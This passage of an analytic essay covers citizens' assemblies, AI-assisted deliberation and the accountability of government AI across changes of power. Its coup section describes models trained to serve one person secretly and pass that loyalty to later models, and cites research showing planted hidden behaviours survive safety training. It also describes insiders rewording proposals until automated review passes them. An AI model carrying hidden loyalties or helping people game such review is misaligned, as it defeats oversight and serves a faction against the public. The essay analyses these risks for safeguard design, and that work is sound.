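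Other measures are less impressive. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that losses from online scams fell by half in the first year of a wider government campaign against fraud. The financial regulator's reports of scam investment advertisements on Meta and Google rose by 7.1 per cent in the first five months of 2025, according to 陳 (2025), a reporter for the news site cnyes. Greater vigilance may explain some of that increase. Chen, in *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, describes well-known doctors who repeatedly have to deny that they endorsed products in fake videos. Impersonation probably fell a lot, but the problem is not solved.

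The law deserves some of the credit because it let the government fine platforms. Meta received the first fine, NT$1 million (about US$33,000), in May 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). That summer the Taipei city government reported 1,763 violations on Facebook in under a month, and Meta removed about 95 per cent of the advertisements within the required 24 hours (Taipei Times, 2025).

Other measures began before the law passed. In late May 2024 the ministry opened a channel through which public figures could report impersonation. By the end of August, 44 had joined and some said the problem was coming under control, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024). The ministry also reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026. Nobody has separated the effects of these measures.

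The assembly's contribution to the law is even harder to establish. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* presents the results as matching a bill the cabinet had recently proposed, which is a weaker claim than saying the assembly produced the bill. The four questions concerned AI and false information in general. Almost 90 per cent of participants supported large fines for platforms that misused AI before the discussion, and 85.5 per cent did afterwards, so the assembly did not create the demand for penalties.

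The assembly's most plausible contribution was to help the measures pass quickly through a parliament in which no party had a majority. Tang says the participants' broad agreement did this, which could well be true, but an opinion poll showing 90 per cent support might have had the same effect. A poll would have misled parliament on one measure, though, because discussion reduced support for making platforms disclose their algorithms from 83 to 56 per cent.

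### What governments do with the results

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide. Records of what happened afterwards are patchy. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) covered nearly 300 processes but had implementation data for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations.

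The true share is probably lower, because governments that follow through have more reason to keep records. Counting recommendations also gives a bicycle lane the same weight as a carbon tax. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that most such processes remain isolated and have little effect on mainstream policy.

A government can act on an assembly's proposals and still disappoint its members, as happened with France's Citizens' Convention on Climate. In 2020 its 150 members made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". Macron immediately rejected three, and others were weaker by the time they became law. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. On average, the members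 rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

A standing assembly ought to do better, because it can check what happened to its recommendations. Ostbelgien's permanent council does this, and in July 2024 the Paris city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the city's standing assembly had written. But the governments in both places chose to create these bodies, so their experience can't show what would happen if an election brought in a party that disliked the assemblies.

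### People who stay away

Most people invited to deliberate do not accept. In Taiwan, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages and got 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in 100. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and heard from about 6 per cent. Organisers choose from the volunteers so that the final group matches the population in age, sex and region, but can easily miss other differences. In Taiwan, 88 per cent of the participants had at least a college education.

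For *Explaining Non-Participation in Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2017), Vincent Jacquet interviewed Belgians who had declined invitations to take part in citizen deliberation. Some were busy, some disliked public meetings or felt unqualified, and others thought the discussion would not influence politicians. If the last group stays away, an assembly will contain too few of the citizens whose trust it is supposed to win back. Paying members and providing childcare help people who are short of time but do little for those who expect to be ignored.

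Whether people outside a citizens' assembly accept its recommendations depends partly on what the government does with them. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere gave 3,102 Belgians descriptions of different ways of making a decision. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, an assembly raised support for the political system when the government adopted its recommendations and lowered support when the government did not.

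Referendums are a harder test, because the whole electorate can reject an assembly's work. Irish voters legalised abortion in 2018 by 66 per cent to 34 after an assembly had recommended it. In March 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care, which the government had reworded from a later assembly's proposals. In Ontario, 63 per cent voted against an assembly's proposed electoral system in 2007. Voters seem to treat an assembly's recommendation as advice, and some never hear of it.

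### Conflict and organised power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that many designs for AI-supported assemblies leave out politics. The designers picture individuals who reason together, set their interests aside and reach agreement. In practice, people enter politics as members of parties, unions, churches and movements, which want different things and compete for power. These groups last beyond a single vote, and people who lose accept the result partly because their side might win the next election.

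Farrell and Han's example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural groups and childcare providers. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which infuriated some members and pleased others. The coalition's leaders had met regularly for years and learned to bargain, so they stayed together. The next year they helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. An assembly of strangers who met for six weekends would have had no such history and no votes to offer a senator.

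American doctors, patients and donors' families spent many years arguing over the formula that decides who gets a donated kidney. Tessler and colleagues see the delay as the process's one serious flaw, which AI might fix. Farrell and Han think the long argument turned people with opposed interests into a community that could accept a compromise. Both may be partly right, since some patients died while the old formula was in force, but a quick statement that nobody had argued over might not have lasted.

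One response is to require politicians to adopt an assembly's recommendations or explain why not, as Ostbelgien does. Journalists and opposition parties can then challenge the explanation, but a government with a secure majority can still reject the recommendations with a perfunctory one. A binding referendum gives the result legal force, but it also brings back the parties and campaign groups, which will do most of the persuading.

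Linking assemblies to existing organisations answers the objection more directly. Ireland's first constitutional convention, which began in 2012, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians, so some legislators had helped to write the proposals that later reached parliament. The Brussels regional parliament has used committees of 45 residents and 15 of its own members. Experienced politicians may dominate such discussions, but they can also defend the result after the discussions end.

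Farrell and Han see a possible use for the Habermas Machine in groups whose members already share interests. A union with 50,000 members could use it to draft a bargaining position, which the members would then have the motive and the means to fight for.

### Who can steer an assembly

Someone who wants a particular answer may be able to get it by controlling the question, the evidence or the summary, without bribing the members.

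| Point of control | How someone could misuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Leave the real choice off the agenda | Let a separate body chosen by lot set the question, and let members change it |
| The experts | Invite witnesses who favour one answer | Let opposing sides each nominate witnesses, and let members call their own |
| The summarising model | Soften or omit an awkward view | Publish the contributions, compare summaries from different models, and let members amend the text and attach dissents |

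Taiwan's assembly shows how much the form of the question matters. After the discussion, 85.3 per cent of participants agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should. So at least 71 per cent agreed with both, although only one of them can have primary responsibility. Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between them, so a minister could have cited the results to support either policy.

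Choosing experts gives the organisers similar influence. In Taiwan, seven scholars advised on the reading material and recommended experts for the public to question. A committee like that can be fair, but participants new to a subject will find it hard to notice a missing argument. If critics of the policy can also nominate experts, participants at least hear the arguments the organisers would have left out.

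The summarising model is the newest of these risks and the hardest to notice. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners describe machine summaries as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Organisers could test a model beforehand by adding invented opinions to a set of real ones and checking whether the summary includes a view held by 10 people in 100. Comparing two models helps less if both were trained on similar text and omit the same things.

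Members also need time to object. In 2024, Ohren and colleagues ran workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin that interrupted the use of an AI tool so that participants would question its assumptions. Four workshops are too few to show how well this works, and the interruptions lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive.

Software that chooses the members needs the same scrutiny. Ohren and colleagues cite the Global Assembly, an international body on climate change. Its selection algorithm left out Pacific island states, which are among the places most exposed to rising seas.

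### Public input into AI models

When an AI company asks the public how its model should behave, it usually controls the question, the evidence and the summary. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, turned the most widely supported ones into a set of rules and trained a model on them.

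The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) found that a model trained on the public's rules was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Public input therefore didn't make the model worse, which removes one reason not to seek it. But this was an experiment, and Anthropic had not promised to use the rules in its products.

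In August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge how a model should respond to difficult requests, then compared their views with its model specification. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and declined others. Users could see that the company had listened, but they could not overrule it. A public vote on the specification would be binding only if a contract or law required the company to follow the result.

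### Where deliberation is worth using

The experiments provide good evidence that AI can help a small group find wording that most of its members can accept. A committee or a residents' association could use it this way now with little risk, because members who dislike the draft can reject it. Polis also seems useful at the start of a decision, when a council wants to know which ideas divide people.

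Citizens' assemblies that used little AI have a respectable record on questions that parties prefer to avoid, such as abortion in Ireland. In Ireland, the members studied and debated the question, and voters then decided it in a referendum. AI could translate documents and answer factual questions in such a process without changing who decides.

Much less evidence supports letting a mass online process make binding decisions. No trial has shown that thousands of people can exchange reasons through a machine and reach a decision that the losers respect. This gap matters most for decisions such as budgets, where money for one group leaves less for another. A union or an industry that loses will keep fighting after the process ends, so elected representatives still have to negotiate with it and answer to voters for the result.

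## Whether AI in government stays accountable when rulers change

A newly elected government takes over the staff, files and software of the one it defeated. If one government buys a system to pay benefit claims faster, the next could use it to quickly cut off its opponents' supporters. Anyone designing such a system therefore has to consider the worst government likely to inherit it, as well as the one that ordered it.

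### What officials can refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag legislators out of the chamber. The commanders did not do so, many soldiers moved slowly, and within hours 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

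Those officials refused, delayed and testified, which software built to obey won't do unless someone designs it to. Lazar and Cuéllar warn in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025) that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton".

Officials also refuse for bad reasons. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky denied marriage licences to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry, and a federal judge jailed the clerk for five days. An automated office would have issued the licences immediately. Software also doesn't take bribes or favour the mayor's friends, and it can record every step. Automation helps both governments that want to apply the law evenly and abusive ones, because fewer people can obstruct them.

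### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most extreme version of this problem. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would need far fewer helpers to seize power. A head of state might openly deploy military and administrative systems that obey one person. Someone inside an AI company might instead train a model to secretly serve them while appearing normal to everyone else, and the model could pass that loyalty on to later models if AI does much of the work of building them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

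Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards for each route. To prevent open loyalty, they want laws, contracts and model specifications to prohibit government AI from serving an individual or helping anyone take power illegally. To prevent secret loyalty, they want independent audits of how companies train their models, and security strict enough to stop employees from tampering with the models. To prevent exclusive access, they want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several parts of government and with outside experts, and to monitor their own staff's use.

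Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about how one could work, though parts of it have some experimental support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted hidden behaviours in language models and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove them. But those behaviours were simple reactions to a trigger, and a model that secretly worked on someone's behalf for years would be much harder to build.

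### Learning what the system will approve

Leaders who dismantle democracy by lawful steps, as Viktor Orbán did, need no coup. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a mathematical model to show how automated administration could help them. The model has three stages:

1. A country has certain safeguards, such as limits on who can use a system and courts that can reverse a decision. These change slowly.
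2. A government under pressure to save money moves decisions into AI-assisted review.
3. A new government inherits the system. There is some chance that it is autocratic.

An agency can't act directly on the uncertain output of a language model, so it writes criteria and thresholds that turn the output into a pass or a flag. If an action passes, it goes ahead. If the system flags it, someone has to revise, delay or block it. Plainly legal actions should pass and plainly illegal ones should be flagged, but lawyers could argue either way about many actions. Peterson calls the line between passing and being flagged the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to whether an AI model shares human values.

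Suppose a new minister wants to turn a business regulator against companies that fund the opposition. If human inspectors do the work, the minister has to persuade many of them to read the rules selectively, and any of them may leak the plan. If an automated system reviews the regulator's actions, the minister's staff can submit an enforcement plan and, if the system flags it, reword it or reorder the steps until it passes. Because the system's criteria are stable, a trick that works once will probably work again.

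The same criteria also make cruder abuse, such as an order to fine a critic without grounds, easy to spot when every penalty needs a recorded reason under a written rule. Standard procedures therefore hinder open abuse, but they make abuse that looks lawful more likely to succeed.

In the simplest version of Peterson's model, the chance that an autocratic government succeeds with lawful-looking abuse is

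p = 1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>, where μ = μ<sub>0</sub> + ηxs.

x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and s is how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. Weaker safeguards make η larger, and μ<sub>0</sub> is the risk that would exist without the system. Scale (x) and standardisation (s) are multiplied because scale gives the government more places to try something, and standardisation lets it learn more from each attempt.

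They also tend to rise together. Suppose an agency's software is unsure about one case in five and passes those cases to staff. Staff examine 200 cases a month if the software receives 1,000, and 1,600 if it receives 8,000. If staff can examine only 800 of the 8,000, the agency must tighten its criteria until the software is unsure about no more than one case in ten.

Peterson does not estimate any of these quantities, so the numbers in the next table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that 80 per cent of decisions go through the system, η is 1, μ<sub>0</sub> is 0, and open abuse would succeed 60 per cent of the time without standard procedures.

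| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 21% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 38% | 41% |
| 1 | 1% | 55% | 56% |

Some standardisation helps a lot, because it makes blatant abuse much harder. Above a standardisation level of about 0.32, little blatant abuse is left to prevent, and further standardisation mostly helps insiders learn. Peterson proves that, under the model's assumptions, the effect changes direction at most once. The turning point comes at a lower level of standardisation when more decisions go through the system or the safeguards are weaker.

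The threshold is the share of decisions handled by AI at which lawful-looking abuse becomes more likely than a country will accept. If the country accepts a risk of up to 30 per cent, a fully standardised system reaches the threshold when it handles 36 per cent of decisions, and a system with s at 0.6 reaches it at 59 per cent. Safeguards that halved η would raise the fully standardised system's threshold to 71 per cent. The risk rises smoothly as AI handles more decisions, so someone has to choose the limit.

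### Why a later government repairs only part of the damage

Suppose a pandemic leads an agency to automate 80 per cent of its decisions under fully standard rules, which puts the chance of abuse that looks lawful at 55 per cent. When the emergency ends, a democratic government wants to reduce that risk. It keeps the records, because they help auditors and courts catch abuse. But it tries to make it harder for insiders to learn the criteria and reuse what they learn, for example by giving each agency a separate review team or stopping ministers' staff from testing drafts.

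To get the chance of abuse below 30 per cent, the government has to cut s from 1 to 0.45. Each cut costs money and may slow services, and a large system is harder to take apart than a small one. If the government stops at 0.6 because the next cut doesn't seem worth the cost, it will have lowered the chance of abuse only to 38 per cent, leaving most of the danger in place for its successor.

This result depends more on the expense of repair and the damage to services than Peterson's explanation suggests. Peterson writes that further repair becomes less valuable politically as the work proceeds, but under the formula it becomes more valuable. In the example, cutting s from 1 to 0.9 lowers the chance of lawful-looking abuse by 3.7 percentage points, while cutting s from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers that chance by 5.2 points. A government that is halfway through has more reason to continue than it had to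 start, unless the expense or the damage grows faster than the benefit. Partial repair is therefore plausible, particularly for big systems, but not inevitable.

### Testing the model

Peterson assumes the government installing the system acts in good faith and considers the risk of an autocratic successor. Governments that expect to stay in power would probably automate more than the model predicts. The model also treats each decision point as a separate chance to succeed. If agencies share software, a trick that works in one may work in all, which would make scale more dangerous.

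Peterson also assumes, for the most part, that standard rules leave the grey area about as large as before. If writing the rules shrank the grey area by settling what the law means, the model would be too pessimistic. If that happened fast enough, standardisation might never become harmful.

The most questionable simplification is that the new government keeps the safeguards it inherits. A real autocrat would try to abolish them. Peterson leaves the weakening of safeguards over time for later work.

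The model does make predictions that researchers could test:

- After a change of government, decisions that pass internal review but face public or legal challenge should become more common in agencies that rely more on AI.
- The effect should be strongest where officials can quickly revise and resubmit a proposal, and weakest where AI only gives advice.
- Agencies that expand automation in a crisis should give up only part of it afterwards.

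Logs showing officials resubmitting the same proposal in slightly different words would be the most direct evidence. Simple comparisons between agencies could mislead, because the agencies that automate most may also handle the most contested work, such as immigration. Following the same agencies through several changes of government would be better.

### Scores that teachers could not check

Records are useful only if someone outside the agency can understand them. In the 2010s the Houston school district rated teachers with a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results. The district used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss, and the teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct,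 because the company kept its formulas and code secret.

The district told teachers that correcting even a known mistake in one score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's score. The court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this violated their right to due process. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

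Houston's software used statistics, not a language model, but it already posed two of the obstacles that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. Trade secrecy kept outsiders from examining the method, and the calculation was too large for the district to review cases one at a time. Language models add a third obstacle, because nobody can reliably question a model about a suspicious reason the way a lawyer can cross-examine an official. A second AI system could check the first, but people would then need grounds for trusting the second.

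Nobody showed that Houston had tampered with its scores. But if a new administration had altered them to get rid of union organisers, the teachers would have struggled to prove it.

### Who decides what a supplier's AI will refuse

Besides keeping secrets, a supplier can influence government by deciding what its system will and won't do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this with control of the SWIFT payments network or the GPS satellites, which lets a state cut others off. A country knows it is being coerced when it loses access, but it may not notice the values in a model specification because they come as part of the product. These defaults matter most to governments without the staff to change them through instructions or further training.

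The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, now called the Department of War, was mainly about something more visible, the terms of a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work. It still banned the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The conflict then escalated quickly:

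- 24 February: Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term within three days.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk.
- 6 March: the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the department had acted reasonably (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting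 of Anthropic*).

The department's claim to legitimacy rests on elections. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws that govern the armed forces, but no one elected Anthropic. If a private supplier can forbid something the law allows, it gains a partial veto over defence policy. The majority also took seriously a practical worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. That worry applies to restrictions built into a model as well as to those in a contract.

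Anthropic bases its claim on its freedom to decide what it sells and on its view that some lawful uses of AI would still be wrong. It says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Existing law may also permit uses that legislators never considered. For instance, US agencies can buy some data about Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine such data into a record of someone's life.

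Both claims have limits. Anthropic's restrictions bind only its own products, and the company can change them, as it had already done for national security customers. The department went well beyond buying from someone else when it labelled Anthropic, an American company, a security risk. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. In October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

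Congress has a better claim than the department or the company to decide how the armed forces may use AI. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would bind every supplier and every future secretary until Congress changed it. Without one, the two are settling the matter in contract talks that voters can hardly influence.

### Safeguards against a government that does not want them

A safeguard that works only while ministers support it gives little protection against their successors. The table lists the main proposals, how a hostile government might remove each, and what would make that harder.

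| Safeguard | How a government could disable it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Stop keeping them or declare them secret | Automatic copies to a court or national auditor |
| Human sign-off with appeal | Replace the people who refuse | Job protection and a duty to publish reasons for dismissal |
| Institutional Safety Levels | Reclassify a risky system as safe | An independent body that sets the level |
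| Several interchangeable suppliers | Keep only those that comply | Judicial review before an exclusion takes effect |
| AI systems bound to follow the law | Change the law, or retrain the system | Independent courts and control over who can alter the system |
| Access for legislators and judges | Cut their budgets or claim national security | Separate funding and their own contracts |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want each decision record to include the inputs, the version of the model and its instructions, the sources it used, and how uncertain it was. Auditors could then change one fact about a claimant, such as their home district, and see whether the answer changes. A law could make any penalty without a complete record invalid, so that switching off the logs would also stop the penalties. This would work only as long as courts enforced the law and officials respected their rulings.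 Another precaution, based on Peterson's model, would be to keep political appointees from searching the records to learn what gets approved.

Human sign-off has a mixed record even under governments that do not oppose it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. The state later found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of about 22,600 in which staff were involved. Staff involvement helped but still left far too many errors, so sign-off needs to come with a real chance to appeal.

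A determined leader can also keep looking for an official who will comply. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and the deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. Still, the refusals caused a public outcry, which a silent software update would not have done, and that outcry helped bring about Nixon's resignation ten months later.

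**Institutional Safety Levels** tie safeguards to what an AI system does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a court that uses AI to draft internal research memos and then starts using it to recommend sentences or bail. The change would automatically require the court to tell defendants about the AI, keep full records, have a person approve each recommendation and allow appeals. Uses with greater impact, such as drafting legally binding text, would need an outside audit or prior authorisation.

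A government could evade the rules by calling its bail software "advisory" and telling judges to follow the advice, so people affected by the system should be able to challenge its classification in court. The levels would also leave out part of the danger in Peterson's model, because a modest system that screens decisions across every ministry may be more useful to an autocrat than a highly capable one in a single office. They should depend on how many decisions use the same criteria as well as on how capable the AI is.

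Using several AI suppliers protects a government from its vendors. It can compare their models' answers to the same case, which might expose a hidden loyalty or a slanted default, and it can drop a supplier that raises prices or changes its model's values. But the easier it is to switch, the less a supplier can restrain the government by refusing, for example, to help it spy on citizens. If a department can replace a model overnight, a refusal would matter only if most of the suppliers joined it, or if the department had to explain publicly why it dropped a supplier for refusing.

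Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI follow the law no matter who gives the orders. Such a system might have refused to help Nixon hide evidence, but it would probably have helped Fidesz force Hungarian judges to retire, because parliament had validly passed the law requiring it. The rule also depends on who interprets unclear laws. If the justice ministry does, the system will follow the ministry's reading. A government that holds a copy of the model on its own servers may also be able to retrain it to stop refusing, which usually takes far less work than building the model. Outside inspectors would need to confirm that the system in use is still the one they approved.

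Legislators and judges need access to capable AI and to the government's records, or they will have to check millions of decisions by hand. They should pay for the AI from their own budgets and choose their own suppliers, so that a minister can't switch it off. A legislature whose majority is loyal to the leader will not use this access, which is a reason to give it to opposition members and the national auditor too.

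Courts also need time to act before an exclusion takes effect. The Department of War's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court in Washington ruled. A law could delay such an exclusion until a judge had held a first hearing, with an exception of perhaps 14 days for an immediate threat. A supplier that refused an order could then explain its reasons to a judge before the government replaced it.
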